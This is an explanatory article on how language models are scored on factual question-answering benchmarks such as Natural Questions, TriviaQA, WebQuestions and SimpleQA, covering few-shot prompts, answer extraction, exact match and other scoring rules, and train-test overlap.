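# Zero-shot, few-shot and exact match: how language models are scored on factual question answering

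## What a factual question-answering score is made of

Factual question answering is a common way to measure what a language model knows. Researchers take a benchmark, which is a fixed list of questions with answers they accept as correct, put each question to the model, and report the percentage it gets right. This score depends on how the model is tested as well as on the model itself. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reported that the model scored 14.4% on the WebQuestions benchmark. *Toolformer* (2023) reported 29.0% for the same model on the same benchmark. Neither team put a solved example in the prompt, but their protocols differed. A protocol is the full set of choices behind a score: the questions, the prompt, the way the model generates text, the method for extracting an answer from that text, the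 scoring rule and the averaging.

Factual question answering is one of a group of tasks called knowledge-intensive. *KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) uses this term for tasks that even people need access to a large body of information to do. Its collection also covers fact checking and informed conversation. Short factual questions are the easiest of these to mark, since the answer is usually a name, a date, a place or a number.

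### Answering with and without documents

A person facing such a question can look the answer up or remember it, and researchers test language models both ways. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, introduced the term "closed-book question answering" for the version that relies on memory. They compared the model to a student who must study everything before the exam and bring no notes. The model receives the question but no documents or search results, so its correct answers must come from its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In the open-book version, a retrieval system first finds relevant passages, often in Wikipedia, and the model receives them along with the question.

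The two versions measure different things, and retrieved text can correct an answer or introduce an error. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) includes the question "In what city was Zijah Sokolović born?" A later version of GPT-3 correctly answered Sarajevo from memory. When the researchers added a retrieved passage, it described a doctor named Ali Sokol, and the model answered with the doctor's birthplace, Orahovac. Over the whole benchmark, retrieval improved that GPT-3 version's score by 7%, and a far smaller model with retrieved passages beat GPT-3 without them.

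Papers do not always make clear which version they report. Many titles use the phrase "open-domain question answering", which means only that the question comes without a passage containing the answer. Some authors use it for systems that search and others for closed-book tests. Closed-book tests also differ. Roberts and colleagues first fine-tuned their model (trained it further) on thousands of questions from each benchmark. Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune theirs, and rightly called their own setting stricter.

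### Five benchmarks

Natural Questions consists of real queries to Google Search, for example "What does the zip in zip code stand for?" (Zone Improvement Plan). In the original version, every question comes with a Wikipedia page. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019) introduced the open version, which discards the pages, keeps only questions with short answers, and drops any answer longer than five tokens (words or pieces of words). This leaves 3,610 test questions.

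WebQuestions, the benchmark in the GPT-3 example, also starts from what people type into Google, taken from the search box's automatic suggestions. One of its 2,032 test questions is "What airport is closer to downtown Houston?", and the answer is William P. Hobby Airport. The answers are names of entries in Freebase, a public database of facts. In *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021) found that WebQuestions questions are generally shorter and simpler than those in Natural Questions.

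TriviaQA's questions are different because the people who wrote them already knew the answers and often included hints. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) gathered the questions from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites and paired them with documents to test reading comprehension. Closed-book tests don't use the documents. The open version has 11,313 test questions, including one about which artist painted "Nude Descending a Staircase" (Marcel Duchamp).

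PopQA, the source of the Sokolović question, tests obscure facts, in response to a concern that existing benchmarks leaned too heavily on famous people and places. Its roughly 14,000 questions were made by putting facts from the database Wikidata into 16 templates, such as "Who is the author of" followed by a title. The dataset also includes the number of views each subject's Wikipedia page gets. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, the best GPT-3 version got 19% right.

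In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, which they made hard on purpose. Question writers saw four answers from OpenAI models and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. Each question also had to have a single, indisputable answer, as in "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). The benchmark has 4,326 questions, including some odd clusters. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) counted 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities and cut the set to 1,000 cleaner questions.

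SimpleQA was created because older question sets had become too easy. A benchmark is saturated when the strongest models score so near the top that it no longer separates them. Wei and colleagues described TriviaQA and Natural Questions as saturated in 2024, and *HalluLens* and Haas and colleagues did the same in 2025.

For small models, nearly the reverse is true. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) reports closed-book scores for six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before the extra training the paper proposes, they scored between 52.3% and 74.7% on TriviaQA and between 24.8% and 44.9% on Natural Questions. All six scored between 2.0% and 5.7% on SimpleQA, so it does little to distinguish them. The older sets therefore remain in use for small models and for testing whether a new method helps. *Search From the Start* (Ponkshe, Je and colleagues, November 2026) used TriviaQA, Natural Questions,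 PopQA and WebQuestions to test whether small models benefit from exposure to web searches early in training. *Search-E1* (2026), a study of models that learn to use a search engine, uses three of these four sets.

### Zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts

The prompt is the text that the model receives. Besides the question it may hold demonstrations, each of which is a solved question-answer pair, and the number of demonstrations gives the setting its name. A zero-shot prompt holds the question, perhaps with an instruction, and no demonstrations. A one-shot prompt holds one, and a few-shot or k-shot prompt holds k. With three other TriviaQA questions as demonstrations, the Duchamp question looks like this in each form:

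| Setting | Text of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Q: Which artist painted Nude Descending a Staircase? A: |
| One-shot | Q: What is solid CO2 commonly called? A: Dry ice Q: Which artist painted Nude Descending a Staircase? A: |
| Few-shot (k = 3) | Q: What is solid CO2 commonly called? A: Dry ice Q: Who wrote the novel The Eagle Has Landed? A: Jack Higgins Q: In which country did the Battle of El Alamein take place? A: Egypt Q: Which artist painted Nude Descending a Staircase? A: |

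In a real prompt, each Q and each A normally starts on a new line. Unlike fine-tuning, few-shot prompting doesn't change the model's parameters. The demonstrations are only more text for the model to continue from.

The number of demonstrations, k, varies widely between papers and sometimes within one. Brown and colleagues drew 64 demonstrations at random from the training questions for their few-shot scores on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. The PopQA researchers gave 15 demonstrations to the freely available models they tested and none to GPT-3, because longer prompts to GPT-3 would have cost more than $3,000.

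How much a model needs demonstrations depends partly on its training. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may follow a bare question with the answer, a paragraph of background or a list of further questions, all of which follow questions on the web. An instruction-tuned model has had further training on requests and replies and usually answers the question, though it tends to do so at length. Haas and colleagues found that current systems often give more information than even a very narrow question calls for. Researchers commonly give demonstrations to base models but not to tuned ones. Ponkshe and colleagues, for example, give their base models four demonstrations and test the same models zero-shot after fine-tuning them on conversations.

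### From prompt to percentage

There are six stages between a question and a published score: the prompt, generation, extraction, normalisation, the scoring rule and the average. The zero-shot Duchamp prompt can illustrate them.

The model generates text by continuing the prompt one token at a time. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step. Beam search keeps several partial continuations and returns the one with the best overall score. Brown and colleagues used beam search with four continuations, and *Toolformer* used greedy decoding. Researchers also cap the output length, and the caps differ widely. Ponkshe and colleagues stop their base models after 24 tokens, while *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) allows 400. Suppose a base model continues the prompt with "Marcel Duchamp, in 1912.", then a line break, then a new question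 about Picasso.

Extraction selects the part of this output that counts as the answer. For a base model, a typical program keeps everything before the first line break, which here leaves "Marcel Duchamp, in 1912." and drops the text that mentions Picasso.

Normalisation then removes trivial differences in form. In the standard procedure, which Roberts and colleagues followed, a program converts the model's answer and the reference answers (those the benchmark lists as correct) to lower case and removes articles, punctuation and extra spaces. TriviaQA lists more than a dozen reference answers for this question, including "Henri-Robert-Marcel Duchamp", "Duchamp" and "R.Mutt", a pseudonym Duchamp used. Several differ only in capitals, so normalisation merges them. The model's answer becomes "marcel duchamp in 1912".

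Next comes the scoring rule, which turns the answer into a mark. Four rules cover most published work.

| Rule | Definition | Mark for "Marcel Duchamp, in 1912." |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match (EM) | The answer counts only if, after normalisation, it equals a reference answer. | 0 |
| Token F1 | The answer earns partial credit for word overlap, as the harmonic mean of word precision and word recall. | 0.67 |
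| Containment | The answer counts if a reference answer appears anywhere in it. | 1 |
| Model grader | A second model receives the question, the reference answer and the output, and decides whether the output is correct. | 1, if the grader judges sensibly |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the answer's words that also appear in the reference, here two of four, or 0.5. Recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, which for "marcel duchamp" is two of two, or 1. F1 is therefore 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or about 0.67. When a question has several reference answers, evaluators usually score the answer against each one and keep the highest score.

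Other names for containment include substring match, inclusion and cover exact match. A model grader can also detect abstentions, where the output is a refusal to answer or a statement like "I don't know". SimpleQA's grader puts abstentions in a separate category.

There is no standard scoring rule, even for a single benchmark. Epoch AI's short guide to TriviaQA, titled *TriviaQA*, lists exact match and F1 as the usual measures. Among papers from November 2026, *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* scores TriviaQA by exact match, and *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* scores it by containment. Ponkshe and colleagues use containment for their base models and a model grader for the fine-tuned ones, so their scores before and after fine-tuning come from different rules.

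The last stage is the average. If m₁ to m_N are the marks on N questions, then

score = 100 × (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N) / N.

The open version of Natural Questions has N = 3,610 questions, so each one moves the score by about 0.03 percentage points. A habit repeated in every answer matters far more. A model that named the right artist, author or city and always added a year, as in the Duchamp example, would score 0% under exact match and 100% under containment.

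Papers that report a single score for several benchmarks average twice. *Search-E1* computes exact match within each of seven benchmarks, then takes the mean of the seven results, so a question from a small benchmark counts more than a question from a large one. Averaging over all the questions at once would give a different score.

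## What the examples in a few-shot prompt change

Demonstrations are a common way to stop a model from adding words, such as a year, that exact match would reject. They can also raise a score for other reasons. To separate these, it helps to write the score as a product:

score = 100 × c × f

Here c is the share of questions for which the output contains the right answer in some form, and f is the share of those right answers that the scoring rule accepts. Demonstrations raise f when they show how long or detailed an answer should be. They raise c when they clarify what kind of answer is expected, make the model less likely to decline to answer, or happen to reveal the answer.

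### A prompt that teaches one-word answers

Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs*, published the five-shot prompt they used for TriviaQA. These are its demonstrations, with the questions paraphrased:

| What the question asks for | Answer in the prompt |
|---|---|
| The decade of Billboard magazine's first American hit chart | 30s |
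| Bruce Willis's real first name | Walter |
| The city David Soul comes from | Chicago |
| Which William wrote *Lord of the Flies* | Golding |
| Where in England Judi Dench was born | York |

Every answer in the examples is a single word. A base model tends to continue the pattern, so it will probably answer the sixth question in a word or two.

The examples in the prompt also show the model how much detail to give. "30s" leaves out the century, and "Golding" leaves out the first name, which the question had already supplied. Whether such short answers improve the score depends on the reference answers. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) reports an average of 13.7 reference answers per question in TriviaQA and 1.2 in Natural Questions. A surname alone therefore has a good chance of matching a reference in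 TriviaQA. If the only reference in Natural Questions were "William Golding", a model that had learned to give just the surname would score zero under exact match.

All five questions have an answer, and nothing in the pattern suggests that "I don't know" is an option. A base model will therefore usually give an answer, even when it has little basis for one. Guessing can only help its exact match score, because a wrong guess scores no lower than an abstention and some guesses are right.

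Brown and colleagues describe a clear case of demonstrations teaching a model the form of an answer. The LAMBADA benchmark tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, but nothing in the passage indicates that exactly one word should follow, so a language model also gives probability to longer continuations. The GPT-3 team rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises and put solved ones in the prompt. Accuracy was 76.2% with no demonstrations, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. The smallest version of GPT-3 fell from 42.7% with none to 22.0% with several, so a model also has to be capable enough to pick up the pattern.

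### GPT-3 and LLaMA with and without demonstrations

GPT-3's scores on three factual benchmarks show how much the effect varies. All are percentages under exact match.

| Benchmark | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |

With 64 demonstrations, GPT-3 nearly tripled its score on WebQuestions and doubled it on Natural Questions. On TriviaQA it gained about a tenth. (The few-shot TriviaQA figure comes from the benchmark's test server and the other two from its development set, so that last step is not quite like for like.)

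Brown and colleagues suggested that a distribution shift might explain the large gains. The questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, may differ from most of GPT-3's training data, and demonstrations help it adapt. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3 was already giving the right answers without demonstrations, but in a form that exact match rejects.

The simpler explanation is that demonstrations changed only f. If so, the formula above implies that f in the zero-shot setting was at most 14.4/41.5, or 35%, on WebQuestions, so GPT-3 would have put at least 65% of its right answers into an unacceptable form. The same calculation gives an f of at most 49% on Natural Questions and 90% on TriviaQA.

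GPT-3 scored 64.3% on TriviaQA zero-shot, which means it gave an acceptable answer to almost two thirds of the questions without any demonstration. TriviaQA's long lists of reference answers allow for variant names, but an answer with a year or an explanation attached would still be marked wrong. GPT-3 must therefore have been giving mostly bare answers already, which is hard to reconcile with a general failure to be brief.

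The problem on the other two benchmarks was probably subtler. Trivia questions often specify the kind of answer expected, as in "by which 20th century artist?", and search queries do this less. WebQuestions answers also have to match the name of a database entry. When the question is which school Burne Hogarth established, the reference answer is "School of Visual Arts", and "The School of Visual Arts in New York" would be marked wrong. The number of reference answers cannot fully explain the gains from few-shot examples, since WebQuestions averages 2.4 per question, twice as many as Natural Questions, and GPT-3 still gained more on it.

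The zero-shot score of 29.0% in *Toolformer* closes more than half of the 27-point gap between GPT-3's zero-shot and few-shot scores on WebQuestions, and only the protocol differed. A good part of the gap therefore seems to come from how the researchers obtained and marked the answers. The comparison is loose, because a more generous protocol would probably have raised the few-shot score too. The two explanations also overlap, because an unfamiliar style of answer is itself a problem of format.

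A model with examples in its prompt can outscore a much larger one without them. On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored 21.0% with 64 examples, while the full 175-billion-parameter model scored 14.6% with none.

Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, found a similar pattern in Meta's LLaMA base models. They reported exact match at four values of k:

| Model | Natural Questions, k = 0 / 1 / 5 / 64 | TriviaQA, k = 0 / 1 / 5 / 64 |
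|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 16.8 / 18.7 / 22.0 / 26.1 | 50.0 / 53.4 / 56.3 / 57.6 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20.1 / 23.4 / 28.1 / 31.9 | 56.6 / 60.5 / 63.1 / 64.0 |
| LLaMA 33B | 24.9 / 28.3 / 32.9 / 36.0 | 65.1 / 67.9 / 69.9 / 70.4 |
| LLaMA 65B | 23.8 / 31.0 / 35.0 / 39.9 | 68.2 / 71.6 / 72.6 / 73.0 |

Going from 0 to 64 demonstrations raised the largest model's score by 16.1 points on Natural Questions but only 4.8 on TriviaQA. Most of the gain on Natural Questions came from the first five demonstrations. The first added 7.2 points, the next four added 4.0, and the remaining 59 together added 4.9.

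The number of demonstrations can change which model scores higher. With no demonstrations, LLaMA 33B beat LLaMA 65B on Natural Questions by 1.1 points, or about 40 questions. With 64 demonstrations, the 65B model led by 3.9 points. Brown and colleagues had noticed that larger models often gain more from demonstrations. The LLaMA models fit this pattern on Natural Questions, but on TriviaQA the smallest model gained the most.

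### How few examples it takes to learn the form

An experiment on reading comprehension measured more directly how much badly formed answers lower a model's score. In *How Optimal is Greedy Decoding for Extractive Question Answering?*, Castel, Ram and colleagues (2022) gave Google's T5 model questions together with passages that contained the answers. They compared greedy decoding, which let the model write anything, with an algorithm that computes the probability of every phrase in the passage and returns the most probable one. The algorithm can choose the wrong phrase, but it cannot produce a rambling or empty answer.

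With no training examples, the algorithm beat greedy decoding by an average of 11.3 F1 points across eight datasets. Fine-tuning the model on 16 examples reduced the lead to 2.8 points, and fine-tuning on 1,024 reduced it to 0.3. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark based on Wikipedia, 33.1% of the greedy outputs were phrases from the passage before fine-tuning, and outputs consisting only of punctuation were common. After fine-tuning on 16 examples, 87.4% of the greedy outputs were phrases from the passage.

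These results also give a rough idea of how much of the improvement came from form. On Natural Questions with passages, 16 examples raised the greedy score from 42.1 to 61.4. The algorithm reached 55.4 without examples, so enforcing the form alone produced about two thirds of the gain. On SQuAD, it produced slightly less than a third. Unlike in few-shot prompting, the examples in this experiment changed the model's parameters. The experiment also did not test what the model remembered, because every passage contained the answer.

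Chen and colleagues tested models both with and without passages. They trained a short string of numerical inputs to place before each question, using up to 50,000 examples per dataset, and left the model itself unchanged. On SQuAD, where the passage contains the answer, this raised the accuracy of a model with 2.7 billion parameters from 36.0% to 83.3%, twice the score of an untuned model more than ten times its size. On closed-book TriviaQA, the small model improved only from 21.4% to 29.2%, while the larger untuned model scored 39.4%. The starting points were not equal, because the TriviaQA prompts already contained the five demonstrations described above. Still, it makes sense that practice at a task helps most when the prompt contains the answer.

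If demonstrations mainly teach form, it should not matter much whether their answers are correct. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by replacing the correct labels in 16 demonstrations with random ones. They used six models, including GPT-3, each with two methods of prediction. Accuracy usually fell by no more than 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification tasks, such as deciding whether a text is positive or negative, and 1.7 on multiple choice.

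Other changes to the demonstrations lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly from the text. The models seemed to rely on the demonstrations for the type of text and the range of possible answers, and much less for the link between a particular text and its label.

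All 26 datasets were classification or multiple choice, though the result is often quoted as if it covered every kind of task. The model had to choose from a list of options, so it could not give a badly formed answer. The finding suggests that a TriviaQA prompt with "Orwell" in place of "Golding" would still teach a model to answer with a surname, but Min and colleagues did not test that. There were also exceptions within their own tasks, such as GPT-J, which lost nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong.

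### The number, choice and order of demonstrations

More demonstrations usually help, with diminishing returns, but Brown and colleagues found that adding more did not always improve the score. Where a benchmark had separate development and test sets, they tried a few numbers of demonstrations on the development set and used the best one on the test set. A few-shot score obtained this way therefore comes from the best of several prompts. The model's context window also limits the number of demonstrations. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, and 64 TriviaQA demonstrations did not always fit.

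Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found in *Calibrate Before Use* that changing a prompt's format, its examples or just their order could move GPT-3's accuracy from near chance to near the best published results. They traced this to a bias towards certain answers, such as those near the end of the prompt and those common in the training data. They corrected for the bias by giving the model an input with no content, such as "N/A", measuring which answers it favoured, and adjusting the probabilities so that all answers were equally likely for that input. This improved average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

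Scores on factual question answering seem to depend less on the choice of demonstrations than scores on sentiment classification do, at least with many demonstrations. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) tried five random sets of demonstrations for judging the sentiment of film reviews, and accuracy ranged from 86.9% to 95.8%. They also ran five tests with randomly chosen demonstrations on each of three factual benchmarks. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.3 points on Natural Questions, 0.4 on TriviaQA and 0.5 on WebQuestions.

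One likely reason is that they drew new demonstrations for every test question, so lucky and unlucky draws cancelled out over thousands of questions. When a study puts the same five demonstrations before every question, a lucky or unlucky draw can affect the whole score.

The order of the examples made little difference in the same study. Five arrangements of 64 examples gave scores between 41.6% and 42.8% on Natural Questions. The best arrangement put the example most similar to the test question last, right before the test question. On the other two benchmarks, putting it first worked slightly better.

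### When a similar question gives away the answer

Those last scores are well above the 29.9% in the GPT-3 paper's table because Liu and colleagues chose demonstrations similar to each test question instead of picking them at random. They used a second model to turn every question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings had similar numbers. For each test question, they used the closest training questions as demonstrations, 64 of them for Natural Questions and WebQuestions and 10 for TriviaQA. They also tested a baseline that copied the answer of the closest training question without using GPT-3.

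| Method | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, random demonstrations | 28.6 | 41.0 | 59.2 |
| GPT-3, closest demonstrations (best version) | 41.6 | 50.6 | 62.4 |
| Copying the closest question's answer | 24.0 | 23.9 | 26.2 |

Using similar questions as demonstrations, instead of random ones, added 13 points on Natural Questions. Some of this gain came from making the question clearer. When GPT-3 was given random demonstrations and asked where the Dewey decimal system came from, it named the Library of Congress. The closest training questions were about where the formula for the area of a circle and the name "Jack Russell" came from, and their answers were people. With these in the prompt, GPT-3 correctly answered Melvil Dewey. None of the three demonstrations printed in the paper mentions Dewey, so this answer seems to have come from the model's own knowledge.

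In other cases the prompt contained the answer. One test question asks which garden the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan are modelled on. The closest training question asks almost the same thing and gives the answer "The Persian style of architecture". GPT-3 answered "The Persian gardens", where random demonstrations had led it to "Shalimar gardens". (The reference answer is "Persian garden". If that is the only one, exact match would still reject the plural.)

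Such near-duplicates are common. Lewis and colleagues checked 1,000 test questions from each benchmark by hand and found that about 30% had a paraphrase in the training set with the same answer. They also compared the answers automatically.

| Benchmark | Test questions repeated in training set | Test answers found in training set |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| TriviaQA | 33.6% | 71.7% |
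| WebQuestions | 27.5% | 57.9% |

Most of the repeats differ only trivially in wording. For example, "Who plays max voice in a goofy movie" is in the test set of Natural Questions, and "who does max voice in a goofy movie" is in the training set. In a sample of 100 pairs, 81 differed by only one or two words. The repeats occur because the standard versions of these benchmarks come from splitting one pool of questions at random, and the pool held many versions of the same question.

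Randomly chosen demonstrations rarely include a duplicate of the test question. Natural Questions has 79,168 training questions, and a test question that is repeated there has 2.8 duplicates on average. A random draw of 64 training questions will include one of those duplicates about 0.2% of the time, which would affect about three of the 3,610 test questions. A search for the closest training questions is designed to find these duplicates, so it could affect up to a third of the test set.

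Leaked answers could account for all of the 13-point gain, though the published scores do not show how much they contributed. Copying alone gets 24.0% of Natural Questions right, and GPT-3 with random demonstrations gets 28.6%. If the two methods succeeded independently, at least one would be right on 45.7% of the questions, which is more than the 41.6% that GPT-3 reached with the 13-point gain. But both methods probably do well on the same easy questions, which would make the true figure lower. On TriviaQA, copying was slightly more successful but GPT-3 gained only 3.2 points, perhaps because it could already answer many of the questions whose answers the duplicates contained.

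Fine-tuned models also benefit from the overlap, since they train on all of these questions. The strongest closed-book model that Lewis and colleagues tested, a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters, scored 36.6% on Natural Questions overall, 77.2% on repeated questions and 9.4% on questions whose answers did not appear in the training set. In *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, Liu and colleagues sorted the questions differently and found a similar gap for this model, which scored 81.5% on repeated questions and 12.6% on questions about a person, place or thing absent from the training questions.

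This matters for comparisons between few-shot and fine-tuned models. Brown and colleagues listed GPT-3's 29.9% beside T5's 36.6%, but T5 had been fine-tuned on near-copies of a third of the test questions, while each GPT-3 prompt contained 64 random training questions.

### Instruction-tuned models and "short answer only"

Most of this evidence comes from base models. An instruction-tuned model can simply follow a request for a short answer. For the Duchamp question, typical outputs might look like this:

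| Prompt | Possible output | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | Marcel Duchamp painted Nude Descending a Staircase in 1912. | 0 |
| The question after three demonstrations | Marcel Duchamp | 1 |
| The question with "Reply with only the artist's name." | Marcel Duchamp | 1 |

The instruction has the same effect as the demonstrations here and uses fewer tokens. For a whole benchmark, an evaluator could write "Give only the answer, with no explanation."

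Studies from 2025 and 2026 support the idea that instructions can replace examples, though they mostly test other tasks. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked instruction-tuned models to solve mathematics problems step by step and put the final answer in a box, a standard mathematical notation. Popular evaluation programs ignored the box and took the last number in the output, so they often marked correct answers as wrong. Eight worked examples appeared to help because they led the models to finish with the answer. When the team changed the program to read the box, the zero-shot prompt outperformed every few-shot prompt on a set of school-level problems.

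The team also replaced parts of the worked examples with "xxx". The examples helped more when only the questions were hidden than when the answers were hidden too. When everything was hidden, accuracy fell to the uncorrected zero-shot level. The models apparently used the examples mainly as a template for the answer. Older and very small models, however, still gained from worked examples after the correction.

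Examples can also lower a model's score. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) asked five models to sort news articles into four categories, with the instruction "Respond with only the category name." Two of the five did best with no examples. Llama 3.3 70B's F1 score fell from 0.91 with no examples to 0.64 with two. Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 0.53 with no examples to 0.86 with one, then fell to 0.55 with eight.

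These swings should be treated with some caution because the test had only 200 articles, and the first version of the program that read the answers scored the 70B model far too low. The corrected version may still miss some answers. The paper says this version accepts "Sci/Tech" as a short form of "Science/Technology", but the search pattern printed in the paper would not match "Sci/Tech".

The recent test closest to factual recall is in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* by Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026). They tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 200 items from each of six datasets. On a fact-checking task, the model scored 80.5% with an instruction alone and 81.5%, 86.5% and 85.5% with 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations. On yes-or-no questions about a supplied passage, it did best with the instruction alone, scoring 90.0%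 compared with 88.0% to 88.5% with demonstrations.

The largest gain on fact-checking was 6 points, or 12 of the 200 items. A score of about 85% on a set that size has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the researchers did not test the difference for significance. Fact-checking depends on what the model remembers, but the model only has to judge a statement, not produce a name or a date, so it has much less to learn from demonstrations about the form of the answer.

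None of these three studies covers open factual questions answered without documents, and the models tested are well behind the best ones available at the end of 2026. The studies also provide little evidence about reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering. Cheng and colleagues used one, DeepSeek-R1, but only to write worked examples for other models. Current models probably need no demonstrations to give a short answer when asked for one, but this is an inference from results on mathematics and classification.

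An instruction can ask for a short answer without conveying a benchmark's conventions, such as whether its reference answers give full names or surnames, or a year or a full date. An evaluator can add these details to the instruction, but has to notice them first, whereas demonstrations from the training set include them automatically. For base models, an instruction is also a weak substitute for demonstrations. The zero-shot prompts for the LLaMA models included a written description of the task, and the largest model still gained 16 points on Natural Questions from demonstrations.

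## How the answer is cut out of the model's output

The demonstrations in a few-shot prompt get a base model to answer briefly, but not to stop afterward. The most likely text after one answer is another question, so the model often makes one up and answers that too, continuing until it reaches the output length limit.

A user of ScandEval, a suite of language-model benchmarks, described a typical case on GitHub. On a Dutch reading-comprehension test, a base model answered "50%." and then generated a new passage about the economic effects of the Black Death. ScandEval ended outputs at a double line break, but this model wrote only single ones, so the extra text stayed in the output. When the user discarded everything after the first line break, the same model's two scores on the test rose from 0.00 to 46.58 and from 14.18 to 62.01.

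An instruction-tuned model usually stops on its own, because each reply in its training conversations ends with a special token. But its answer is often inside a full sentence, so cutting off the end of the output may not isolate it.

The scoring rule applies only to the text that the extraction program keeps. If the program discards the correct answer, even a perfect grader will mark the response wrong.

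### Five ways to find the answer

A stop string is a sequence of characters that ends generation as soon as the model produces it. For a few-shot prompt, it might be a line break or "Q:". Stop strings save computing time, but the model never generates the rest of its output. An evaluator can instead let the model continue and score only the first line. For a short answer the result is the same, and the full output is still available if the first-line rule turns out to be bad.

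Both methods assume that the answer comes first. An evaluator can instead ask an instruction-tuned model to mark its answer. For example, EvalScope's *trivia qa*, a version of TriviaQA that supplies a passage with each question, prompts the model to end with a line of the form "ANSWER: [ANSWER]". A program can then take whatever follows the marker, so the model can write an explanation first. This fails when the model omits or alters the marker, for instance by writing "Final answer" or adding bold type.

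A pattern search looks for text of a certain shape, such as the last number in the output or the words after "the answer is". It suits mathematics and multiple choice better than factual questions, since a name has no fixed shape. Small changes to a pattern can change a score greatly. EleutherAI's *lm-eval v0.4.2 Release Notes* record that new patterns and prompts raised one model's score on a set of reasoning tasks from 0% to 42%. On a set of school mathematics problems in English, new patterns alone raised a score from 0% to 50%.

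The evaluator can also give the question and the output to a second model and ask it for the shortest phrase that answers the question. This works with almost any wording, but the second model may add information that isn't in the output. If the first model wrote "It was one of the Duchamp brothers", the second might shorten this to "Marcel Duchamp", and the first would get credit for a name it never gave. The evaluator can guard against this by rejecting any phrase that doesn't appear word for word in the original output.

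### LLaMA's rule

For the LLaMA models, Touvron and colleagues used greedy decoding and extracted the answer by "stopping at the first line break, final dot or comma". They then normalised the answer and scored it by exact match. Every prompt, including the zero-shot ones, began with the line "Answer these questions:".

Because it also cuts at commas, this rule is stricter than keeping the first line. The Duchamp answer that failed exact match earlier would pass under it, but a correct answer can also be cut short and fail. The table compares the two rules on the Duchamp answer and two other constructed outputs, assuming that LLaMA's rule cuts at the first full stop and that the reference answers are "Marcel Duchamp", "July 4, 1776" and "J. R. R. Tolkien".

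| Question | Output | First line: text kept and exact match | LLaMA's rule: text kept and exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which artist painted Nude Descending a Staircase? | Marcel Duchamp, in 1912. | Marcel Duchamp, in 1912. (0) | Marcel Duchamp (1) |
| When did Congress adopt the Declaration of Independence? | July 4, 1776 | July 4, 1776 (1) | July 4 (0) |
| Who wrote The Hobbit? | J. R. R. Tolkien | J. R. R. Tolkien (1) | J (0) |

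A more lenient scoring rule would not fully correct for answers that were cut too short. Containment gives "July 4" no credit because the year is missing, while token F1 gives it 0.8. A model grader that receives only "J" has no basis for accepting it.

The date is the more worrying case because it affects a whole type of question. Full dates in the American style have a comma before the year, so if a model copies this style from its demonstrations, cutting the answer at the comma would remove the year every time. It would also remove the second half of many place names, such as "Houston, Texas".

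The Tolkien case depends on what "final dot" means. If it means only a full stop at the end of the line, the initials are kept. But then an output like "Marcel Duchamp. He painted it in 1912." would keep its second sentence and fail exact match. Someone reproducing the LLaMA scores would have to choose a reading or look at the original code.

### Settings inside a shared program

Many teams extract answers with the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a free program from the research group EleutherAI. Hundreds of papers have used it, according to EleutherAI's page for a recent version, *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026). Each benchmark in the harness has a configuration file that can set the prompt, the stop strings, the filters that clean up the output and the default number of demonstrations. If the file leaves out the generation settings, the harness turns off random sampling and uses the text that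 separates the demonstrations as the stop string, according to a copy of the code on Hugging Face.

These files are easy to get wrong. The first mistake listed in EleutherAI's *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* is writing the stop string "\n" in single quotes. Double quotes make it a line break, but single quotes make it a backslash followed by the letter n, which a model will hardly ever write, so the stop string has no effect. EleutherAI also warns that a filter may not fit the format of a model's output, and that leaving out the number of demonstrations is not always the same as setting it to zero, because the file may contain a different default.

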